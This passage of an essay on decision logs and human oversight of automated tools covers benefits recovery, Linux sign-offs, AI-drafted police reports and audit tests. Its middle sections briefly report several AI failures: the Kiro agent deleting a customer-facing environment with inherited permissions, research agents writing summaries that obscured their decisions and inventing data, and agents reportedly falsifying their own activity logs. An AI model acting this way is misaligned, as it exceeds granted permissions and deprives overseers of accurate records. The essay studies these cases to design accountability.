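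One proposal is a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose that the owner writes, no more permissions than the purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it.

The benefits tool follows fixed rules, but it also runs at night and acts on new data, so the agency could register it in the same way. The entry might name R.K. as owner and give the purpose as "find claimants overpaid because their earnings rose". The tool would be allowed to read wage data and recommend recoveries but not send letters, and it would stop on 31 March unless R.K. renewed it. The stated purpose gives people something to compare the results with. This claimant's earnings hadn't risen, so a demand to her suggested that the tool was doing something else. R.K. could easily end up renewing the tool with another quick click, though, unless he or she had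 to look at recent errors first.

### Amazon and the "user error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI coding tools. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent called Kiro make changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

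Amazon blamed a 13-hour AWS outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI a "coincidence". The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions.

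The two accounts of the outage could both be true. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) reports that the AI coding assistant Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it deploys changes, but had inherited wider permissions from the engineer operating it. Kiro may have chosen the deletion but been able to carry it out only because a person had set the permissions wrongly.

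"User error" doesn't identify the user, who might be the engineer who ran Kiro, the person who configured the permissions, or a manager who allowed agents to inherit an engineer's permissions. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times's sources said AWS didn't require peer review for such changes until after the incidents. If that is right, someone with authority over the whole process had left the safeguard out, and "user" is a poor description of that person. A log could obscure responsibility further if it recorded the agent's actions under the engineer's account. An agent with its own identity and few permissions would have been easier to trace and might not have been able to delete the environment.

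In March, a second argument began over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but CNBC found that the document no longer mentioned AI by the time of the meeting it was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

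The Financial Times also reported that a new rule in Amazon's retail business would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. This is less certain than the peer review at AWS, because Amazon disputed the reporting and says the newspaper partly corrected it. Even if the rule exists, a senior engineer with a long queue of changes to approve would be in much the same position as J.M.

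Outsiders can't determine what caused these outages without the logs. But the deleted reference to AI, whatever prompted the deletion, is a reason to keep every version of an incident report and the name of whoever changed it.

### Who may sign: the Linux rules

Everyone who contributes a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Linux developers have argued in public about what this signature means when software generated the code.

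The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* currently forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line. Only a human can certify the right to submit a patch, and whoever submits it must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. A contributor therefore can't blame the tool for a bug.

Until recently the Linux kernel's rules also asked contributors to disclose the AI tool they used. The version for kernel 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version, according to the kernel documentation of the time. A later version called only for "LLM" (large language model). Neither version worked well. In the 7.3 development cycle, 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag, according to a count by the news site LWN cited in Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus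 Explains*. At a meeting of senior developers on 8 October 2026, one maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors used such tools. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others did not disclose their use because they feared a backlash.

People at the meeting agreed to drop the tag, and the current text no longer includes it. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, a separate document on generated content was to stay unchanged, so the project has not entirely given up on transparency.

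The sign-off survived partly because the project can reject a patch that lacks one. Nobody could check the disclosure, because contributors work on their own computers and a patch without the tag might have been written by hand or by a machine. A benefits agency runs its own software, so it can record the tool's part automatically instead of relying on J.M. to admit to it. But the sign-off has the same weakness as "accepted". It proves that someone took responsibility for the code, but a maintainer still has to ask whether they understood it.

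### Who should write the log

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory took a similar view of authorship under stricter rules. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to add two test cases to TMAP8, which simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion energy systems. TMAP8 follows a nuclear industry quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the work.

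Under these rules, the person directing the agent is the author of the code, however much of it the agent produced. If the agent counted as the author, the person who prompted it could claim to be an independent reviewer. Instead, someone else has to review the code, and the reviewer can't be another agent.

The checking was necessary because the agent made mistakes in two cases. In one, it copied an ambiguity in the published paper it was using and left a term out of an equation, so the model overestimated how much tritium the material trapped. Human review and testing exposed the mistake. In the other, a developer asked the agent to read data points off a graph, and it invented some of them without indicating any uncertainty.

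The researchers also kept logs of the agents' sessions, with summaries for human readers. They found that the AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They had only two test cases and do not say how often this happened, but anyone who had only the summary would struggle to notice such omissions. Agents also forgot written instructions during long sessions and might overlook an instruction to save the raw session log, so Bhave and colleagues recommend that the code repository copy the log automatically whenever someone submits work.

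Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs in July 2026. They reach the same conclusion from this more alarming case, and their rule is that the system watching an agent, never the agent itself, should record the agent's actions.

The decision log should have more than one author. At the benefits agency, software that neither the tool nor J.M. can edit should record the times, the data, the version of the rule and the contents of the screen. People should write the parts that only they know, so J.M. would enter the reason for accepting, the payroll specialist would enter the objection, and R.K. would answer it. An AI-written summary may help an investigator find the right page of a long log, provided the agency keeps the original. Raw logs take up a lot of space, and Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping recent ones in full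 and compressing or simplifying older ones. Simplifying is risky for a benefits agency because a claimant may challenge a demand years later.

### Does naming a reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, would probably object that much of this effort is misplaced. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion to override the system, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them rely on people to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

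If Green is right, requiring a reviewer can do harm. D.A. might never get permission for a tool that demands money from claimants on its own, because people would ask how often it was wrong. With J.M. reviewing, D.A. can reply that a trained officer decides every case, and the agency adopts a tool it would otherwise have rejected. On this view, when the tool fails, attention turns to J.M. and away from the agency's leaders and the vendor, and having J.M.'s name in the log makes the reviewer easier to scapegoat.

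In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warn lawmakers against assuming that a person and a machine together will combine the strengths of both, since the combination can have faults that neither has alone. They also list the different jobs that a human in an automated process might do, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and taking the blame. To correct errors, an officer needs time, information and the power to say no, but an officer can take the blame just by being named. D.A. should therefore have to say which job J.M. is doing, and the law should regulate the whole arrangement of people and software.

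Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the benefits tool, the agency would have to test whether officers working at the planned speed could spot wrong demands. If they couldn't, D.A. would have to change the design or give up the tool, and could not defend it by pointing to J.M.'s presence.

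Green's objection is convincing against a log that names only the reviewer, but much less so against one that also names R.K. and D.A. His proposal creates more decisions that need an owner, because someone has to write the justification he asks for and vouch for the evidence. Even if the tool were approved in advance, the claimant still wouldn't know whether anyone had looked at her file. The log can name people at both levels, and Green's argument is a good reason to start with the upper one.

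Adding names also has risks. In Islamabad's paper files, a long row of signatures left nobody responsible for a decision, and three names on J.M.'s entry could have the same effect if all three people signed the same statement. Having each person sign a separate statement should make that less likely. A spokesperson could also mention only J.M., unless the claimant and her lawyer can see the other two names.

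The agency could reduce these risks by collecting the signatures from the top down. D.A. would sign first, stating that officers have the time, information and authority to correct the tool, and citing the test results. If D.A. won't sign, the agency should not record J.M.'s click as a decision.

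## Recording the judgement when an outcome is accepted

Suppose D.A. has signed, and J.M. now has the time and authority to examine each case. A log that records only "accepted" still won't show whether J.M. examined a particular claim, and within a few months J.M. will have forgotten it among thousands of others. The agency therefore has to record J.M.'s thinking while the case is open, in a part of the decision log that could be called a judgement record. Its fields cover what J.M. saw, what J.M. thought before seeing the tool's answer, why J.M. accepted it, and what J.M. changed and still doubted. Most of these fields take time to complete, and officers in a hurry can fill them with meaningless entries.

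### What the reviewer saw

Software can record the screen without any effort from J.M. It can save an image of the page, or save the data and the page layout so that an investigator can rebuild the page. An image is safer, because the claimant's employer may correct her wages after the decision and a rebuilt page might show the corrected figures. At about 200 kilobytes an image, 300 cases a day take up roughly 15 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The images contain private details, so the agency should limit who can open them and delete them once nobody can challenge the decision.

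The investigator would want to know whether the screen showed the claimant's pay dates. If it listed wages on 1 and 29 May, J.M. could have noticed that the payments were 28 days apart. If it showed only a total for May, J.M. had no way to see the error, and the investigator should ask who designed the screen.

The record should also include what the agency told J.M. about the tool's reliability. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes IBM's Watson, a cancer treatment system that did not make clear how confident it was in a suggestion or when the suggestion applied. Doctors did not understand how it reached its conclusions, and came to supervise it only by signing off as a formality.

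The log can also show which documents J.M. opened. If J.M. never opened the wage file, J.M. almost certainly didn't read it. But opening a file is weak evidence of reading it, and officers who know that managers count opened files will open them all. Closer surveillance, such as eye tracking, would be intrusive and still wouldn't show what officers understood.

### The reviewer's own view first

The agency could hide the recommendation until J.M. has entered a view. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept a recommendation.

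The best-known evidence in its favour is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. In the study, 199 people online swapped ingredients in meals for ones with fewer carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs, known as cognitive forcing, made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

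Doctors have had less success with cognitive forcing. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which it did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, though that trial did not involve AI advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it with an AI system that gradually failed.

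The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They were told that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but its advice was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before they heard each sound. The other half listened, gave their own answer, and could change it after seeing the advice.

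Across both groups, the share of correct final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first made no significant difference overall. In the last block, people who had answered first got 52% of the sounds right, compared with 65% for the other group, though with 24 people in each group the gap could partly be chance. Their unaided answers had not become significantly worse, so on balance they were changing correct answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable.

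Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt their own judgement instead of the system. They acknowledge that a quiet laboratory differs from a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient but has less time. A benefits office differs from both, but the study gives little reason to expect that J.M. would catch more errors by answering first.

Answering first does make the record more informative. Without the first answers stored by the software, the researchers could not have known that people had abandoned correct ones. If J.M.'s first view were on file, an investigator could tell whether the officer had independently concluded that the claimant owed about £3,000 or had thought she owed nothing and given way. That record might also protect J.M. in court, as the extra reading did for the radiologist in Bernstein's mock-jury experiment.

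At the benefits agency, J.M.'s queue contains only cases the tool flagged, so J.M. knows what the tool recommends without seeing the recommendation. J.M. could enter "overpaid" each time and usually match the tool. The agency could ask for an approximate sum, which is harder to guess, or mix unflagged claims into the queue.

An officer's honest first view might still repeat the tool's mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. An officer who has learned to add up wages by calendar month could independently arrive at the tool's incorrect figure of £3,180.

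### Reasons for accepting

The Home Office's IPIC tool requires users to give reasons only when they reject its outcome, and the obvious correction is to require reasons when they accept it too. *Human-controllable AI* argues for this in medicine, because doctors who must justify a decision have to judge independently rather than rely blindly on AI.

The usual objection is that compulsory reasons turn into boilerplate, and there is good evidence that they often do. In 2017 Michael Wang and colleagues published an analysis of more than 23,000 progress notes from a San Francisco hospital. In a typical note, staff had typed 18% of the text and copied 46% from elsewhere, and the software had imported the rest. Some copying is sensible, because a patient's history doesn't change overnight, but a reader can't tell which sentences someone thought about that day.

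Police in New York used to tick reasons on a form each time they stopped someone in the street. Jeffrey Fagan, an expert witness for people who sued the city, found that officers cited a "high crime area" in more than half of stops, and about as often in low-crime areas as in high-crime ones. The officers' reasons were almost useless as an account of individual stops. But Fagan could show this only because officers had recorded their reasons and he could compare them with crime figures. An investigator who checks the boilerplate in a log against the facts can at least discover that officers weren't giving real reasons.

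The agency can make that check easier by asking for a fact about the case instead of a justification. For example, J.M. might have to select the wage payments that show an overpayment and write one sentence about them, such as "Two wage payments in May put her over the earnings limit." An investigator who knew that the claimant was paid every four weeks would see from this sentence where J.M. had gone wrong, but not from "Recommendation appropriate", which could be written about any case.

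This approach works less well if J.M. uses AI to write the sentence. A language model can produce a specific and plausible remark about pay dates for each of the 300 cases in a few minutes. If it draws on the tool's calculation, the log will contain the tool's reasons twice, once under J.M.'s name. The agency should not offer a button that drafts the reason, and the software can record whether J.M. typed or pasted the text. But no field in the log can prevent J.M. from retyping a chatbot's answer from a phone.

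A short conversation is harder to fake. At the end of the day, a colleague could choose two or three of J.M.'s cases and ask how J.M. reached a view, without showing the written reason. This also comes closer to the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock set for useful accountability. J.M. may have forgotten a routine case by then, so one poor answer proves little, but an officer who can never explain the decisions in their cases probably isn't making them.

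Requiring J.M. to give the same reasons for accepting an outcome as for rejecting it would do little to change J.M.'s incentive to accept, as the payoff table showed. The stronger argument for the requirement is that the recorded reasons leave evidence of mistakes that J.M. and the tool share.

### The machine's draft and the officer's changes: Draft One

Some tools write text for a person to edit, so a single acceptance can cover hundreds of words. A well-documented example is Draft One, from Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report, with bracketed gaps where the officer should add details. The officer edits the text, signs an acknowledgement, and then submits the report or copies the text into another system.

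In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation based partly on records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One did not keep the draft once an officer had copied the text and closed the window.

Suppose a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture. The officer may have seen it, or the software may have inferred it from what people said, since it does not process the video. A report may also state that the suspect agreed with an accusation when he only said "yeah" to show that he was listening. Without the draft, people would have to rely on the officer's memory to tell the officer's words from the software's.

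The audit log was not much help because it recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports that officers had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure in each report, so it could use a keyword search, which found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon had also told one police department about a bug that let officers get around safeguards at least three times. The safeguards were meant to stop officers from submitting drafts unread.

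Axon was open with its customers about the missing drafts. In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, a product manager said that the company did not store them "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another manager compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody requires an officer to save every version of a report while rewriting it. Axon also maintains that officers remain responsible for their reports. In a written reply to a human rights organisation, it stressed the importance of human decision-making and of controls that keep officers "in-the-loop". Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) states that careful review is "YOUR responsibility".

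The word-processor comparison is reasonable for drafts that officers write themselves, because the officer wrote every sentence, including any that were later deleted. With Draft One, as EFF points out, the software also writes text. Axon is right that officers must answer for the reports they sign, but a court may still need to know whether a false sentence began as the officer's lie or as a software error, because those call for different remedies.

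### What California now requires

California's governor signed a law about these reports, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), has four main requirements:

- **Disclosure:** the report must name each AI program used and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- **Signed verification:** the officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
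- **First draft:** the agency must keep the first draft that the AI produced for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail:** for the same period, the agency must be able to identify who used the AI and which recordings, if any, it worked from.

Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This should make officers less afraid of keeping drafts, because a lawyer can't treat the machine's mistake as something the officer once claimed.

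EFF notes that Utah also passed a law in 2025, which requires a disclaimer and a certificate that the officer checked the report. California's law goes further by requiring agencies to keep the first draft. According to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), a police lobbying group objected that the original bill would have made agencies keep every version. The final law covers only the first draft and the official report, and does not require a record of who made each change between them. It also sets no penalty for agencies that fail to comply.

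When the governor signed the law, EFF pointed out that police using Draft One would have to save the drafts themselves, stop using the product, or get Axon to change it. Axon has since added a setting that keeps the original draft, but agencies must switch it on, according to the May 2026 version of its guide. Administrators can also have drafts deleted along with the related recordings, though Axon warns against this if an agency must keep reports for longer than recordings. In Axon's own records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of an incident deletes the whole original draft, unless staff download it first.

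A less obvious weakness is that the retained draft may contain the officer's own words. Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can dictate or type details for it to include. It does not store these details, although the audit trail shows whether the officer gave any. An agency can even allow drafts that use no recording at all. If an officer dictates "he raised his fist", the sentence may appear in the original draft as though the software had written it, and someone comparing that draft with the final report would credit the software with the officer's observation. It isn't clear that such a draft meets the law's definition of a first draft, which is one "produced solely by artificial intelligence". To separate the two authors properly, the agency would have to keep the officer's input as well.

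Public evidence of compliance is thin, and no audit of how agencies are complying with the law appears to have been published. In October 2025, a Fresno police spokesperson told KVPR that Draft One already gave them disclosures, acknowledgements and an audit trail, and that they were working with their vendor on storing the first draft. *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described Los Angeles preparing to use Axon's report tool and San Diego looking for a similar product, months after San Diego police had banned officers from using AI that the department had not approved. The article also quotes Ian Adams, a criminology professor and former police officer, whose recent study found that AI-generated reports were rated significantly worse on accuracy.

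### What edits can show

A saved draft shows which sentences the officer changed, but it gives little evidence of whether the officer checked the others against the recording or even read them. A large number of edits therefore doesn't prove that the officer reviewed the whole draft carefully, though an agency might treat it as proof.

Draft One lets agencies require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before submitting a report. Moving or deleting words counts towards this requirement. A hurried officer could therefore meet it by rearranging a paragraph, and an officer whose draft was already accurate would have to make pointless changes. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* also describes plans for Draft One to learn each agency's usual style changes, so that officers have fewer to make. The number of edits would then fall even if officers were reading just as carefully.

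Agencies can also have the software insert obvious errors, such as a mention of a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. This shows that someone looked through the text, but not that they would have noticed a wrong name or an invented threat.

Edits are more useful as evidence about the tool. If officers keep correcting the same kind of mistake, the tool's owner can fix it. A document from Axon (2025) describes using language models to summarise edits and remove personal data, so that the company can keep the resulting insights indefinitely. At the benefits agency, the log should store the tool's sum and draft letter alongside the versions J.M. approved. R.K. could then look for patterns, such as officers repeatedly reducing sums for people with four-weekly pay.

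### Doubts

J.M. may accept a recommendation while thinking it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A log that offers only "accept" and "reject" records this the same way as complete certainty. Adding options for "cannot tell" and for accepting with a question attached would help.

A confidence rating is quicker to enter but harder to interpret. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' average confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale as the system failed, although most of them hadn't noticed the failure. A drop that small would mean nothing in one officer's ratings, but R.K. might see it in an average over many officers and thousands of cases, and know that something had changed before anyone could explain what. This is a guess based on one small experiment.

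A recorded doubt must also have an effect. If J.M. writes "Is she paid every four weeks?", the software should hold the letter and send the question to R.K., who has to answer by name. If the software sends the letter anyway, the agency has written proof that it ignored a warning. Its lawyers will then want the field removed, and officers will learn to leave it blank. The agency could also promise not to discipline an officer for a doubt that proves unfounded, though it can't control how a court will interpret one.

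If recording a doubt protects J.M. and has no downside, J.M. has a reason to record one for every case. An officer who marks all 300 cases as uncertain has passed the day's work to R.K. To discourage this, the agency could accept only doubts that name something a colleague can check, and tell J.M. what the check found, which would also help J.M. learn.

People who read only a summary may never see the doubts. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies included several dissenting opinions in their classified assessment of Iraq's weapons. A Senate committee later found that the public version did not name the agencies that disagreed and omitted one dissent about Iraq's drones. A monthly report would have the same fault if it counted J.M.'s case as "accepted" without mentioning the question.

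### What a signature adds

Organisations often ask for a signature to make people take a statement seriously. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top before starting. In 2020, they and two colleagues published six further studies, including a much larger repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments, and found no such effect. The following year, outside researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in another of the original experiments, which used mileage figures from an insurance company's customers, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. So there is no good reason to think that moving J.M.'s signature to the top of the screen would make J.M. more careful.

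A signature does not always mean that the signer has checked the document, as foreclosures by American mortgage lenders showed in 2010. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute. They included affidavits stating that he had personal knowledge of the borrower's debt, but he had not read them in full or checked the facts himself. The press called this robo-signing. Several large lenders suspended foreclosures, and in 2012 the five biggest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with federal and state authorities over this and other abuses.

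Courts rely on an affidavit because the person who signs it claims to know the facts. Stephan didn't know them, so the problem was more serious than the paperwork error lenders described, even though many of the borrowers had fallen behind. But his affidavits at least made a definite claim about what he knew, so a lawyer could question him and prove it false. The "Accepted" recorded by J.M.'s click is too vague to disprove in this way.

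Draft One's standard acknowledgement is more definite. Officers must type their names under a statement that says, among other things, that they have reviewed the report "in detail" and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The audit trail keeps the full wording. However, an officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software requires this signature. By default, a newly created role with permission to use Draft One lets an officer read the transcript but not watch the video, so the officer might sign without being able to check the footage.

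People can also start signing out of habit. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warns chiefs that an officer may check the first few drafts closely but pay less attention after dozens of good ones. He adds that the officer, not the software, will have to testify. He advises agencies to be ready to show who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it and how it was created.

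The signed statement should therefore describe something the person did in this case. From January 2027, California will prohibit lawyers from filing court documents containing citations they have not personally verified. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) says a lawyer probably can't rely solely on someone else's check. Verifying a citation is a specific task that another person can repeat. J.M. might similarly write, "I checked her wage payments. I have not confirmed how often she is paid." The second sentence matters as much as the first because it shows R.K. what nobody has checked yet.

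### The benefits entry, rewritten

With these fields, the morning's (still invented) entry might look like this:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:03 | Software | Shows J.M. the claimant's benefit and wage payments, without the recommendation. Saves an image. |
| 09:22:10 | J.M. | First view: "Probably overpaid, by about £3,000." |
| 09:22:12 | Software | Shows the recommendation to recover £3,180 under version 4 of the pay rule (owner: R.K.). Saves an image and the draft letter. |
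| 09:22:57 | J.M. | Evidence: wages paid on 2 and 30 May last year, and on 1 and 29 May this year. Reason: "Two payments each May put her over the earnings limit." |
| 09:23:52 | J.M. | Doubt: "The payments are 28 days apart. Is she paid every four weeks?" |
| 09:24:07 | J.M. | Accepts £3,180 subject to the answer, with no changes to the letter. Signs: "I checked her wage payments. I have not confirmed how often she is paid." |
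| 09:24:08 | Software | Holds the letter and sends the question to R.K. |

J.M. still accepted a wrong recommendation, but an investigator could now see that J.M. read the wages, misunderstood them at first and then noticed what was odd about them. If R.K. replied that the rule was correct and released the letter, the log would show who dismissed the question and when. If J.M. had never noticed the 28 days, the written reason would still show the mistaken assumption, and R.K. could search for other claimants with the same pattern.

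The time these fields take depends on the design. The following figures are rough guesses, and the agency should replace them with timings from its own officers:

| Field | Added seconds per case |
|---|---|
| Images and drafts | 0 (automatic) |
| First view | 20 |
| Evidence and reason | 45 |
| Doubt | 10 (about 5 if there is none, and 55 in the one case in ten that has one) |
| Signed statement | 15 |
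| **Total** | **90, or a minute and a half** |

For 300 cases a day, that comes to seven and a half hours, or roughly one more officer's workday. This adds about 15% to the 50 hours a real review already takes, but each record takes far longer than the eight seconds J.M. originally spent. An agency that added the fields without adding staff would get boilerplate reasons and signatures like Stephan's.

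The agency could save some of this time by requiring all the fields in only a random tenth of cases. In the rest, officers would record just the evidence and reason, but could still raise a doubt. Recording would then take a little over four hours a day, plus any time spent on doubts, and officers would still have to read all 300 files.

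## Testing from the log whether anyone judged

A single entry can't show whether officers usually examine the cases they sign, even if it records J.M.'s reasons and doubts. With thousands of entries, an auditor can look for signs of careful review or rubber-stamping in how long officers take, how often they accept a recommendation (the acceptance rate) and how often their overrides are right. The auditor can also plant cases with a known wrong recommendation (seeded cases) and count how many the officers catch.

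Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 recommendations that J.M. and colleagues handled before the agency introduced the fuller record. All the agency figures below are invented.

### Design and operation

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much evidence a manager's signature on a monthly report provides. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), guidance from the US regulator of company auditors, separates a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would catch serious errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as prescribed, and it operates well if they do so. According to the guidance, a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a control operated well.

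In one example, a company's branch accountants compare each month's expenses with the forecast and investigate large differences. The auditor first asks whether the accountants would investigate any difference large enough to matter. Then, for selected months, the auditor obtains the figures the accountants used, repeats the comparison and checks whether the accountants found the same differences.

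At the benefits agency, the auditor could test the review's design by giving an experienced officer J.M.'s screen, several claims from people paid every four weeks, and plenty of time. If the screen shows only a total for May, the officer will miss the errors too. In that case the design is at fault, and there is little point in timing J.M.'s clicks. If the screen shows the pay dates and the officer finds the errors, the auditor can then test whether J.M. and colleagues find them on an ordinary day.

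The agency can't conclude that the review works because few claimants complain, since some will pay a wrong demand without ever learning that it was wrong. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors that they can't infer that a control works merely because their other checks found no errors.

PCAOB inspectors examined 309 company audits and found that in 46 of them (15%) the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the company's controls. Poor testing of managers' reviews was a common fault.

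### Time per case

The officers spent an average of 8 seconds on each recommendation, or about 22 hours in total. Reading each file for 4 minutes, less than half the time a full check takes, would have required about 667 hours. If the officers had read all the files before the recommendations appeared, they would have needed about 645 hours that are not recorded in the log. Staffing records would show whether anyone was available to work those hours.

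In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported much shorter times at Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, a company doctor signs the rejection. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 4 minutes a claim, they would have spent about 20,000 hours.

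Some claims may have received even less than 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 rejections at once. In a log, a batch like that would appear as dozens of decisions with the same timestamp, and an auditor should look for these before calculating any averages.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

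The times are strong evidence that doctors did not read the files, but they don't show how many of the rejections were wrong. In at least one case, Cigna wrongly refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would have heard nothing further about most of its mistakes. It sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so it already had the data for a time test but used it to track output.

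The log can show that an officer had too little time for a proper review, but a long time doesn't prove that a review took place, because the officer may have been doing something else. An average can also hide large differences between outcomes. In an ICO case study, a recruiting manager reads the answers of "green" candidates but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The average across both groups might still seem long enough for a proper review, so the auditor should time each outcome separately.

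Another useful check is whether officers take longer over harder cases. Someone who reads the files will usually need more time for a claimant with three jobs than for one with a single monthly wage. If J.M. spends about 8 seconds on each, J.M. probably isn't reading the files.

### Deciding the cases again

To find out whether the officers were right, the auditor has to ask other people to decide some of the cases again. These reviewers should see the file as it stood on the day of the first decision, but not the tool's recommendation or the first officer's answer. If a reviewer disagrees with the first officer, a payroll specialist can settle the matter.

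Officers rejected 150 of the 10,000 recommendations and accepted 9,850. The auditor gives the second group of reviewers all 150 rejected cases and one in ten of the accepted ones, chosen at random.

| First officer's answer | Cases decided again | Recommendation was wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 150 of 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted | 985 of 9,850 | 34 | 340 |

By this estimate, the tool was wrong about 400 times and the officers caught 60 of those errors, or 15%. Because the estimate comes from a random sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 20%.

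Only 40% of the overrides were correct, but this is much better than chance. If officers had rejected 150 recommendations at random, about six of the rejections would have been correct. So the officers were identifying some of the wrong recommendations, even at 8 seconds a case.

The officers also rejected 90 correct recommendations, which added 90 new errors to the 340 they missed. The total is 430, compared with 400 if nobody had reviewed anything. The auditor can tell from the overrides alone that review added errors, because review reduces errors only if officers reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. At ten minutes a case, checking the 150 overrides takes 25 hours. Checking the 985 acceptances takes another 164 hours, and the auditor needs to do it only to find out how many errors the officers missed.

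A count of errors gives a wrong demand and a missed debt equal weight. If a wrong demand does more than one and a half times as much harm as a missed debt, the 60 wrong demands that officers stopped outweigh the 90 debts they let go. Someone at the agency, presumably D.A., ought to set the ratio of harms in writing before seeing the results.

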